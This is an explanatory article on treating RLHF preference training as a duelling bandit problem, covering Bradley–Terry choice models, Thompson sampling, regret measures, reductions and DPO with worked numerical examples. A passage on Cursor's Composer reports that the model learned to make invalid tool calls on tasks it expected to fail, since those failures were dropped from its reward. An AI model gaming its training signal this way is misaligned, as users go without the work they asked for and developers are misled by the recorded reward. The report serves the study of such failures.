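# Preference training as a bandit problem: regret, posterior-mean choice and Thompson sampling over candidate responses

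## What are preference training and a multi-armed bandit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Over many thousands of such choices, training shifts the model towards the sort of answer that people pick. A multi-armed bandit, a much older idea from mathematics, is a repeated choice among options of unknown value, where the chooser learns what an option is worth by trying it. Much of the theory of RLHF treats the possible responses to a prompt as the options of a bandit. This is useful partly because human judgements cost money and a model can write far more responses than anyone could read, and bandit theory addresses how to choose which option to try next.

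### From human choices to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a web page, it assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Being good at this does not by itself make a model good at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. The resulting model was named InstructGPT.

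The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that a team of about 40 contractors had written to a set of prompts. The resulting model later also served as the fixed reference model: further training started from it and penalized the new model for departing from it.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking implies a choice within every pair, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices. This second network takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people would tend to prefer.

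The last step used no human labels at all. The language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy so that high-scoring responses became more likely. The quantity that PPO pushed up, for a prompt x and a response y, was

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

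Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. A response that the policy writes four times as often as the reference model incurs a penalty of β log 4, or about 1.39β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. Theoretical papers often write its weight as 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy optimized hard enough for the score will settle on responses that the estimate overrates.

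In OpenAI's tests, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. That recipe and GPT-3 are both outdated, but preference training is still in use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, call RLHF "an essential component" of post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on text. They make the remark in their introduction and cite papers from 2022 and 2023 for it, so it supports the general point but is weak evidence of how any laboratory trains its current models.

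### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model to choices requires some assumption about how a hidden quality turns into a choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If response i has reward r_i and response j has reward r_j, then a rater prefers i with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Suppose one prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. Nobody sees these numbers. When a rater compares C with A, the gap in reward is 0.5, so C wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. The rater therefore picks the worse response in about 38 of every 100 such comparisons. Between A and B the gap is only 0.1, so A wins about 52.5% of the time, which is hard to tell from a coin toss without many comparisons.

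Theorists commonly scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap is then 1, for which the formula gives 0.73, so a response with reward 1 still loses to one with reward 0 in about 27% of comparisons. Real raters are also noisy, though for more complicated reasons. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

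For each recorded choice, the researchers used the formula to compute the probability that the reward model gave to the winning response, and took minus its logarithm as the loss. If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and C at 1.0 and the rater picks C, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the rater picks A, it is about 0.97. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which moves the scores toward the values that make the observed choices most probable.

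### The bandit problem

"One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes people's money. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the story that gives the multi-armed bandit problem its name, in which a gambler plays a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random and has its own average payout, which the gambler doesn't know. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. In the simplest version, a pull either succeeds or fails, and each arm has an unknown probability of success.

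To earn money now, the gambler should pull the arm with the best record so far, which is called exploitation. But a short record can mislead, and an arm with a poor or empty record might be the best one, so the gambler also has reason to try other arms, which is called exploration. Each pull used for exploration is one the gambler could have used on the current favourite. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much less the gambler's choices earned over all rounds than the best arm would have earned.

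A gambler who never explores can get stuck on a bad arm for good. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The gambler knows nothing at first and so rates every arm at 0.5. Suppose the first two pulls go to the worst arm and both succeed. Its estimate rises above 0.5 while the other two stay there, so the gambler pulls it again. With more pulls, the estimate settles near the true value of 0.7, which is still higher than 0.5, and the gambler may never try the arm with the 0.9 success rate. More data from the bad arm can't correct the mistake, because the estimate for that arm is already accurate and the gambler lacks data about the others.

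### Thompson sampling

One fix is to pull a random arm every so often. Thompson sampling is more selective about which arms to try. It requires the learner to keep a probability distribution over what each arm might be worth, instead of the single estimate that was enough for the gambler above. This distribution, called the posterior, combines the learner's initial beliefs with the data.

The Beta distribution is the convenient choice for yes/no outcomes. Beta(a, b) describes belief about a success rate between 0 and 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat and represents complete ignorance. Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

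In an example from the online tutorial *Thompson Sampling*, drug 1 has worked in one of four patients and drug 2 in two of four. Starting from a uniform prior, the beliefs are now Beta(2, 4) for drug 1, with mean 0.33, and Beta(3, 3) for drug 2, with mean 0.5. A learner following the posterior-mean policy always picks the option with the highest mean, and so gives the ninth patient drug 2. With only eight patients' worth of evidence, though, the two distributions overlap a good deal.

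Thompson sampling draws one random success rate from each distribution and acts as if the draws were the true rates. If the draws are 0.41 for drug 1 and 0.36 for drug 2, the next patient gets drug 1. With these two distributions, drug 1 gets the higher draw about 26% of the time, which is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that drug 1 is the better drug. In general, the probability that Thompson sampling picks an arm equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm is the best one.

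The outcome then updates the belief about the drug that was given. If drug 1 works, the belief about it becomes Beta(3, 4) and its chance of being chosen next time rises to about 39%. If it fails, the belief becomes Beta(2, 5) and the chance falls to about 20%. Nobody has to decide how much to explore or when to stop exploring. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow, and the draw for a clearly worse arm is almost never the highest.

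Thompson sampling has an advantage over random experimentation once some arms have been ruled out. In another example from Russo and colleagues, the learner has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm only five times, with two successes. The second arm is clearly worse than the first, but the third arm's success rate is still very uncertain. A learner who occasionally picks an arm at random tries the second and third arms equally often. Thompson sampling gives the first arm about 82% of the pulls and the third about 18%, and practically never pulls the second.

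William R. Thompson of Yale's pathology department introduced Thompson sampling in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933). He was concerned with planning research, and he defended using "data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when a decision cannot wait for more. According to Jacko (2018), his method would on average produce better outcomes than splitting subjects equally between treatments, and the paper is now considered the first formulation of the bandit problem. Thompson extended the method from two arms to many in 1935. Academics then mostly ignored it for decades, although several people rediscovered it independently.

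### Bandits that answer with a comparison

Thompson's patients either recovered or did not, and a slot machine pays a definite sum. A person comparing two responses gives only a preference between them, not a measured outcome for each. Bandit theorists had faced this problem in web search well before anyone trained a chatbot.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) considers a company that installs a search engine for a new customer and has several built-in ranking methods to choose from. Users will not put a number on the quality of a results page, but if the engine interleaves the results of two methods on one page, their clicks indicate which method they prefer. The paper therefore changes the bandit problem so that in each round the learner picks two arms and finds out only which of them won. A companion paper, *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval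 Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims), covers the case where the ranking methods form a continuous range. A journal version of the first paper appeared under the same title in 2012.

Their algorithm for a finite set of arms keeps one arm as champion and compares it with each remaining rival in rotation. It drops a rival once the results show with high confidence that the champion is better. If a rival proves better than the champion, it replaces it. The last remaining arm gets all the remaining traffic. The process takes longer when the arms are closely matched, because the number of comparisons allowed for separating two arms grows as one over the square of the winner's margin above 50%. Among the three responses above, C beats A by a margin of about 12 percentage points and A beats B by about 2.5, so by this rule telling A from B takes roughly 24 times as many comparisons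 as telling C from A.

Bradley–Terry, one of the two choice models given as examples, assigns each arm a positive strength. Arm i beats arm j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Setting each strength to exp(r) gives the formula that RLHF uses.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the setting for their PPO step as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response". The reward model scores the response and the episode ends. This is a bandit setting because the next prompt doesn't depend on the last response, unlike in a board game, where each move changes the position the player faces next.

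In this environment, though, the payouts come from the fitted reward model, so the policy can pull as many arms as the computing budget allows without further human judgement. That scarce resource is used in the previous step, where somebody has to choose which responses the labelers will compare. For InstructGPT, most of those responses came from the models trained by imitation and some from later policies. Ouyang and colleagues note that the process can also be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Each repetition brings back the gambler's choice between using raters' time on responses that already look good and using it on responses whose quality is still very uncertain.

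## How does a set of candidate responses become a bandit problem?

A set of candidate responses becomes a bandit problem if we fix one prompt and a list of K responses to it, and treat each response as an arm. This is the duelling bandit problem that Yue and colleagues posed for search engines, with responses in place of ranking methods and a rater's choices in place of clicks. Real preference training has many prompts and a practically endless supply of responses, but these are easiest to add once the small case is clear.

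### One prompt and K fixed responses

A table called the preference matrix describes the rater's choices. Its entry P(i, j) is the probability that response i beats response j. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) states that P(i, j) and P(j, i) must add up to 1, because one of the two responses must win, and that P(i, i) must be 1/2, because a response has no advantage over its own copy. For K responses, that leaves K(K − 1)/2 probabilities that could take any value from 0 to 1, which is 3 for three responses and 4,950 for a hundred.

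The following matrix shows the win probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model for responses A, B and C, which have true rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.378 |
| B | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.622 | 0.646 | 0.500 |

C is more likely than not to beat each of the others, and A is more likely than not to beat B. The learner observes only wins and losses, not these probabilities.

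A preference matrix can exist without any rewards behind it. Wu and colleagues call this unrestricted version the general preference model, and treat Bradley–Terry as the special case in which a hidden reward produces the probabilities. Bradley–Terry is much more restrictive because the log odds that i beats j must equal r_i − r_j, so they add up along a chain. C leads A by 0.5 and A leads B by 0.1, so C must lead B by 0.6, which gives the 0.646 in the table. With a hundred responses, 99 differences determine the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs. Theorists like rewards in large part because of this structure. If raters compare A with C and B with C, the learner also gains information about A against B, even though no one has compared that pair.

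Not every matrix of win rates fits a set of rewards. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) reprints a matrix that earlier researchers estimated from a working search engine with six ranking methods. The best method beat the second best in 55% of comparisons, and the second best beat the fourth in 56%. Under Bradley–Terry, the best should then beat the fourth about 61% of the time, but the estimate was 54%. Some of that gap might be sampling error, but no set of rewards reproduces the table exactly.

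The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) collects several weaker assumptions that lie in between. One is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i tends to beat j and j tends to beat k, then i's margin over k is at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The running example satisfies this condition, since C's margin over B is 0.146, against 0.122 for C over A and 0.025 for A over B. The search engine's matrix violates it, with a margin of 0.04 where the condition requires at least 0.06. A general matrix can even contain a cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In that case, "the best response" needs a new definition.

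### What a comparison reveals and hides

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. This matters little when choosing among A, B and C, because adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves C ahead by the same amount. With several prompts, raters still compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards wouldn't change any prediction. The data therefore can't show whether a good poem written for one prompt is better than a good proof written for another.

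Comparisons also reveal differences slowly. After n comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first response wins. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 425 comparisons for C and A and about 400 for A and B. That is hardly enough for A and B, because the gap between them is only 0.1. A rater's absolute scores could be noisy too, but a comparison yields at most one bit of information.

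Comparing a response with itself gives the learner no information. Each copy wins with probability 1/2 whatever the reward, so the result is, as Ailon and colleagues put it, "an unbiased coin". A gambler who pulls the favourite lever again earns money and also improves the estimate for that lever, but a learner that shows a user C twice gives that user the best available response and learns nothing about C. To learn anything about C, it has to show C next to another response, which in this example is worse. Ailon and colleagues remark that a real interface would display the two identical options as one, so the user would see a single answer and not be asked to choose.

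### Many prompts and fresh candidates

A chatbot's best response depends on the prompt. Bandit theorists use "context" to mean whatever the learner sees before choosing. Here the context is the prompt, and the problem is called a contextual duelling bandit. For each prompt, the learner picks two responses, and the probability that the first one wins depends on the prompt and the pair. In the usual theoretical set-up, which Wu and colleagues also use, each prompt is drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

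Theorists assume a single reward function r(x, y) for all prompts x and responses y. The learner estimates this function from all comparisons together, and can then score responses it has never seen. If every prompt were instead a separate bandit with its own matrix, comparisons on one prompt would not help with the next. With 31,000 prompts and three responses to each, the learner would have to estimate 62,000 unrelated reward differences.

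*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version with a finite set of arms. Most earlier work assumed that reward is a weighted sum of known features, but Verma and colleagues fit a neural network, using essentially the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF. Their main accuracy guarantee covers the difference between the rewards of two arms, which they note is natural because the learner observes only differences. The guarantee is looser for pairs unlike those that raters have already compared. It also requires an extremely wide network, and the experiments use synthetic data, so the result supports the idea of learning a shared reward function but provides little evidence about any particular chatbot's reward model.

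A finite list of arms is still a poor description of what a language model can write. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a more practical version, which it describes as an instance of the contextual duelling bandit. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano writes N = 100 new candidate responses. The learner scores these with its current reward model and uses an exploration rule to select two. A simulated rater picks the winner, and the learner updates the reward model after every 32 comparisons.

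The final policy in this experiment similarly has Gemini Nano write N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, a procedure known as best-of-N. Dwaracherla and colleagues use it as a substitute for PPO that takes less compute. They note that N acts much like the weight on the KL penalty, since a small N keeps the output close to what Gemini Nano would otherwise write. If the model writes a certain excellent response in 1% of attempts, that response has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and about a 63% chance among 100.

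Unlike the gambler, the learner cannot keep a tally of wins for each arm, because the candidates are new each time and a given response may never appear again. It has to estimate each response's reward using a reward model that generalises from other responses. Its uncertainty must therefore be about the reward function as a whole.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family generates sixteen candidates per prompt, and the learner chooses one of the 120 possible pairs. Training updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 comparisons, whereas the 2024 experiments kept the language model fixed. Earlier comparisons therefore influence which candidates the learner can choose from later.

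Both experiments simulated human raters with a reward model built on a much larger language model. The reward model assigned two scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned them into a random choice. The simulated rater therefore fits the formula, but the learner's smaller model may not be able to represent the rater's reward function. The researchers made the simulator larger on purpose, because real people are also more complicated than the model fitted to them.

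### Turning comparisons into ordinary rewards

Most bandit algorithms take a number as input after each pull. There are many of these algorithms, with well-understood guarantees, so reusing them would be convenient. A reduction makes this possible by converting comparisons into numbers.

Ailon and colleagues call the two responses in a comparison left and right. In their Doubler method, the left response comes from a fixed distribution for a long stretch of rounds, while an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right response. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 if its choice wins and 0 if it loses.

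Suppose the left response is always A during the first stretch. Under Bradley–Terry, choosing A on the right wins half the time, choosing B wins 47.5% of the time, and choosing C wins 62.2% of the time. This is a slot machine with three levers, and a decent algorithm will eventually pull mostly C. The next stretch lasts twice as long, and the left response is now drawn at random from the responses the algorithm played on the right during the previous stretch. These are mostly C, so the left response is now usually better than A. The algorithm starts afresh, and over time both sides settle on the best response.

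The proof uses a simpler formula than Bradley–Terry, in which i beats j with probability (1 + r_i − r_j)/2. Under this formula, C would beat A 75% of the time. Because the formula is linear, a given loss in win rate always corresponds to the same loss in reward, whatever the opponent. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows in proportion to log T over T rounds, Doubler's regret grows at most in proportion to (log T)². A second method, MultiSBM, removes the extra log T factor by running a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible left response.

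Their third method, Sparring, is the simplest. One algorithm picks the left response, another picks the right, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Ailon and colleagues could not prove that it works, since each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing, but it had the lowest regret in all of their simulations. These covered six arms, five sets of rewards and three choice formulas, including Bradley–Terry, as well as the search engine's matrix. The results give some reason to think that the approach works without the linear formula, though a language model can produce far more than six responses.

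In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) instead place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface fixes one baseline response at the start. When the algorithm needs the reward of another response, the interface has raters compare it with the baseline several times, then inverts the choice formula to convert the response's win rate into a reward difference.

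With A as the baseline, C might win 622 out of 1,000 comparisons. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives C a label of log(622/378), or about 0.50. If B wins 475 out of 1,000, its label is log(475/525), or about −0.10. The algorithm then works with rewards of 0 for A, −0.10 for B and 0.50 for C. These are the true rewards minus 0.5, and subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the choice.

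To avoid asking for a thousand comparisons every time, the interface also keeps track of all the reward functions that are still compatible with the data. If their predictions for a new response are nearly the same, the interface returns a label without asking for any comparisons. The total number of comparisons then depends on how complicated the reward function might be and how accurate the answer needs to be, but does not grow with the number of responses the algorithm tries. For K unrelated responses and a target error of ε, the bound on this total is proportional to K²/(α²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the smallest slope of the choice formula over the possible range of reward gaps.

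On this basis, Wang and colleagues argue that preference feedback need not be much harder to learn from than reward feedback, because one can keep the existing algorithms and ask a limited number of extra queries. That number depends heavily on α. For single responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the slope of the Bradley–Terry formula never falls below about 0.197, so 1/α² is about 26. If rewards added up over many steps and gaps could reach 10, the slope would fall to about 0.000045, and 1/α² would be nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues describe the number of queries the interface needs as large, and they give a specialised algorithm with a better bound for some problems.

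They also prove that some such condition is necessary. If the choice formula is unknown, or is perfectly flat in places, the data may not determine the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. The formula is flat, for example, for a perfectly reliable rater, who always picks the better response. The difficulty comes up whenever an action has a random outcome. Suppose that one action leads to B or C with equal probability and another leads to A for certain. The first action has an average reward of 0.7, which is better than A's 0.5. If A's reward were 0.9, the second action would be better, yet a perfect rater would rank the three responses in the same order. An unreliable rater's mistakes give information about how large the gaps in reward are. A ranking would be enough to pick the best of a few responses to one prompt, but the size of the gaps matters once there is a KL penalty, because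 the penalty trades reward against distance from the reference model.

The two reductions use the choice formula differently. Ailon and colleagues use it only in the proof, and their algorithms take only wins and losses as input. The interface of Wang and colleagues inverts the formula to produce labels, so a wrong formula gives wrong labels. The reductions also differ in what the rater has to read. Doubler moves both responses towards the best one, while the interface keeps showing the same arbitrary baseline, which is fine for a paid annotator but would annoy a user.

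### RLHF and DPO in one frame

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly all methods of preference training as contextual duelling bandits. The prompt is the context, a response is an action, and a human rater supplies the comparisons. The methods share one loop, in which a prompt arrives, the learner picks two responses, the rater chooses one, and the learner adds the result to its data and updates itself. The learner is the whole system, including the language model and, if there is one, the reward model.

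Standard RLHF goes round this loop once, or a few times with large batches. Online RLHF keeps going round it with the latest policy. DPO (direct preference optimisation) omits the separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the KL penalty, which is that the best policy for a reward function r is proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(η·r(x, y)). Turned around, this gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = (1/η) · [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − log( π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ) ]

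The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward difference for every pair of responses, which is enough to compute a Bradley–Terry preference probability. Take η = 1, and suppose the policy generates C twice as often as the reference model does and A equally often. The implied reward difference is log 2, or about 0.69, so the implied probability that C beats A is 2/3. The true probability is 0.622, so with enough data, training would reduce C's advantage over A from a factor of 2 to about 1.65. Online DPO makes the same kind of update, but on pairs that the current model has just generated.

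This common description makes it easier to see where methods differ. Liu and colleagues ask whether a method keeps learning from comparisons of its latest responses, and whether it deliberately chooses which responses to compare. Online DPO keeps learning in this way but doesn't choose its comparisons, because it shows the rater whatever two responses the model produces. In their 2024 experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues choose pairs carefully but do not update the language model. The description covers so many methods partly because it requires little of them. A method can be a duelling bandit algorithm even if it explores poorly and no theorem about regret applies to it.

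Liu and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the loop. When a company learns from its own users, the quality of every response matters because a user receives it. If the company pays annotators instead, poor responses in the comparisons do no harm as long as the final model is good and the labelling is cheap.

### What the model assumes

Taken together, these formulations rest on five assumptions.

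1. The arms stay fixed. In the K-armed version, the learner chooses from the same K responses in every round. In the version with sampled candidates, the corresponding assumption is that the language model writing them stays the same, which holds for Dwaracherla and colleagues and not for Asghari and colleagues.

2. Each episode contains one choice. The whole response counts as a single arm, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next.

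3. The rater is stable. The same two responses to the same prompt always have the same probability of winning, whoever does the rating and whenever they do it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* calls this the stochastic setting, as opposed to an adversarial one in which the preference matrix can change from round to round.

4. A known formula, nearly always Bradley–Terry, converts differences in reward into probabilities of winning. The general preference model drops this assumption.

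5. The true reward function is among those that the learner considers. If the learner considered only functions that increase with the length of a response, and C happened to be the shortest of the three, it could never arrive at the true rewards, however many comparisons it collected.

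## What does regret measure when the feedback is a comparison?

For a gambler choosing among levers, regret is the total payout lost by not always pulling the best one. This definition doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, which involve two responses and give no payout. A theorist has to decide how to combine the amounts by which the two responses fall short of the best one, and whether to measure those amounts in hidden reward or in win probability. Papers make different choices, sometimes using the same name for different definitions, and a learner can have no regret under one definition and a lot under another.

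### The shortfall of a pair

Suppose the learner shows a rater A and B, with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and leaves out C, whose reward is 1.0. Measured in reward, the regret is the best reward minus the average of the two on show:

r_best − (r_i + r_j)/2 = 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55

A hundred rounds with this pair would add 55 to the cumulative regret.

Theorists who don't want to assume rewards use the margin by which the best response would beat the one shown. Write Δ_i for the probability that the best response beats response i, minus 1/2. In the running example, Δ is 0.122 for A, 0.146 for B and 0 for C. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* gives three ways to combine the margins of a pair:

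- Average regret is (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2, which is 0.134 for A and B.
- Strong regret is the larger of the two margins, 0.146.
- Weak regret is the smaller of the two, 0.122.

Yue and colleagues interpret such numbers as shares of users. If 1,000 users each saw C next to a random choice of A or B, about 634 would prefer C. If the learner showed only C, each user would compare C with a copy of itself, and about 500 would choose each copy. The difference is 134 of the 1,000 users, which gives the average regret of 0.134.

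For small gaps in reward, the margin under Bradley–Terry is about a quarter of the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, average regret is between 0.23 and 0.25 times the reward regret, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other up to a constant. Liu and colleagues define regret as the sum of the two margins, which is 0.268 for A and B, and then rewrite it in terms of reward, which gives 0.55. The two versions are roughly proportional but not equal, and the proportionality fails for very wide gaps, because a response that trails by 10 has almost the same margin as one that trails by 5.

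Papers define "strong regret" differently. Yue and colleagues originally defined it as the sum of the two margins. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (2024), use half the sum, which is the average regret above. Chen and Frazier, in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (2017), ignore the margins and count 1 for every round in which either response is not the best. A hundred rounds of A and B therefore have a strong regret of 26.8, 13.4 or 100, respectively, or 14.6 if we take the larger margin.

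| Pair shown | Reward regret | Average regret | Strong regret (larger margin) | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0 |
| A and A | 0.50 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| C and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What it costs to keep learning

Average regret is zero only in the last row, where the learner compares C with itself and so learns nothing. A learner with low average regret must therefore use nearly all its rounds to compare C with itself. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, had to adapt the standard lower-bound proof for this reason, and they count comparisons of the winner with itself separately from the others.

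Most algorithms in the survey deal with this by splitting the rounds into two phases. The learner first looks for the best response until the chance of a mistake is at most 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds. It then shows its choice twice in every remaining round. A mistake adds at most 1 to the regret in each of at most T rounds and has probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. However, the learner has to know T in advance.

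Weak regret removes the conflict. Any pair that includes C has zero weak regret, so once the learner has found C, it can keep showing C and use the other place to test alternatives. Whether weak regret is a sensible measure depends on the product. Chen and Frazier give the example of a food delivery app, where a user loses out only if their favourite restaurant is missing from the suggestions. For a search engine that interleaves two rankings, they prefer strong regret, because mixing a good ranking with a bad one gives a worse page than the good ranking alone. A chatbot that shows two drafts side by side is somewhere in between, because the user can take the better draft but still has to read the other one.

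The choice of measure changes how regret grows. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, scores each response by its wins minus its losses and always shows the two highest scorers, favouring responses already on show when there is a tie. If C beats A in the first round, the scores are 1 for C, −1 for A and 0 for B, so C faces B next, and the two stay on show until one of them falls below A's score. As C's lead grows, a run of unlucky losses becomes less likely to displace it. The expected number of rounds without C stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs.

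That limit can be large. For three responses with the win rates above, Chen and Frazier's bound is about 39,000 rounds, mainly because it depends on the closest pair, A and B, and A beats B only 52.5% of the time. Saad and colleagues found an algorithm whose bound depends only on the margins of the best response over the others. The bound is proportional to K/Δ_min, where K is the number of responses and Δ_min is the smallest of those margins. In the example, K/Δ_min is 3/0.122, so the bound is about 25 in units of margin, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on K/Δ_min in general.

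### Who pays for a bad response

All these measures add up the loss from every round. Simple regret is only the shortfall of the response finally adopted. If the learner adopts A, its simple regret is 0.5 in reward, and if it adopts C, its simple regret is zero, whatever it showed people in earlier rounds.

Which of the two matters depends on whether poor responses go to live users, who came for an answer, or to paid annotators, who earn the same wage either way. Liu and colleagues treat learning from live users as a problem of exploring while exploiting, measured by cumulative regret. They treat learning from paid annotators as best-arm identification, where the aim is to find the best policy with as few comparisons as possible. They mention that ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two responses, in which case both have to be good.

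A method can have low simple regret and high cumulative regret. Suppose, as a rough rule, that a learner stops comparing two responses once the expected gap between their win rate and one half is two standard errors. That takes about 1,600 comparisons for A and B, 63 for C and A, and 43 for C and B. A knockout tournament that begins with A against B would compare the two worst responses about 1,600 times before comparing the winner with C. Its cumulative reward regret would be about 900. The method of Yue and colleagues compares the current champion with all its rivals in rotation. Even if A were the first champion, this method would drop A as soon as C had beaten it, and its cumulative reward regret would be about 63. Both learners adopt C, so both have zero simple regret. Yue and colleagues make the same point about an earlier tournament method, which needs close to the fewest comparisons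 possible but can have arbitrarily high regret.

Liu and colleagues argue that Dwaracherla and colleagues mix up the two problems, because their 2024 experiments use a version of double Thompson sampling, which is designed to keep cumulative regret low, but judge it only by the quality of the resulting policy. The same search procedure can serve both problems, though. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses one procedure to find the best response and changes only the steps around it. For best-arm identification, the learner stops once it is confident enough. For weak regret, it keeps comparing the champion it found with challengers. For strong regret, it alternates further searches with rounds that compare the champion with itself.

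Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model on live users, who receive the poor suggestions it makes while learning. The editor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. In the company post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain and two colleagues (2025) report that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted and rejected. The training method only works on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to keep releasing new versions. Each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

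Users of Cursor's Tab accept or reject a single suggestion, so this is an ordinary bandit problem rather than a duelling one, and its rewards have a real zero. In the post's simplified version, an accepted suggestion has a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is 15%, the reward for showing the suggestion averages −0.10, so showing it has a regret of 0.10 compared with showing nothing. If the chance is 40%, showing nothing has a regret of 0.15. Cursor says the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and the post doesn't estimate how much users lost during the experimentation.

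In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. They report that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after it passed a set of automatic tests. The tests limit how bad a version users can receive, which is one practical way to limit regret. The post also includes an example of regret measured with the wrong reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Training then taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. The recorded reward left out these failures, even though users still hadn't got what they asked for.

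### The best response when there are no rewards

Regret is measured against the best response, which so far has been C, the one with the highest reward. If the win rates don't come from rewards, "best" needs another definition, and theorists mainly use four.

- A Condorcet winner beats every other response more than half the time. There may not be one.
- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other responses. There is always at least one, but ties are common.
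- A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against all the responses, including its own copy. It also always exists, and the size of each win matters.
- A von Neumann winner, or Nash policy, is a way of choosing responses at random that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

Under Bradley–Terry, the four agree. C beats both A and B, and it has the highest Borda score, at 0.589 against 0.468 for A and 0.443 for B. The Nash policy is to always show C.

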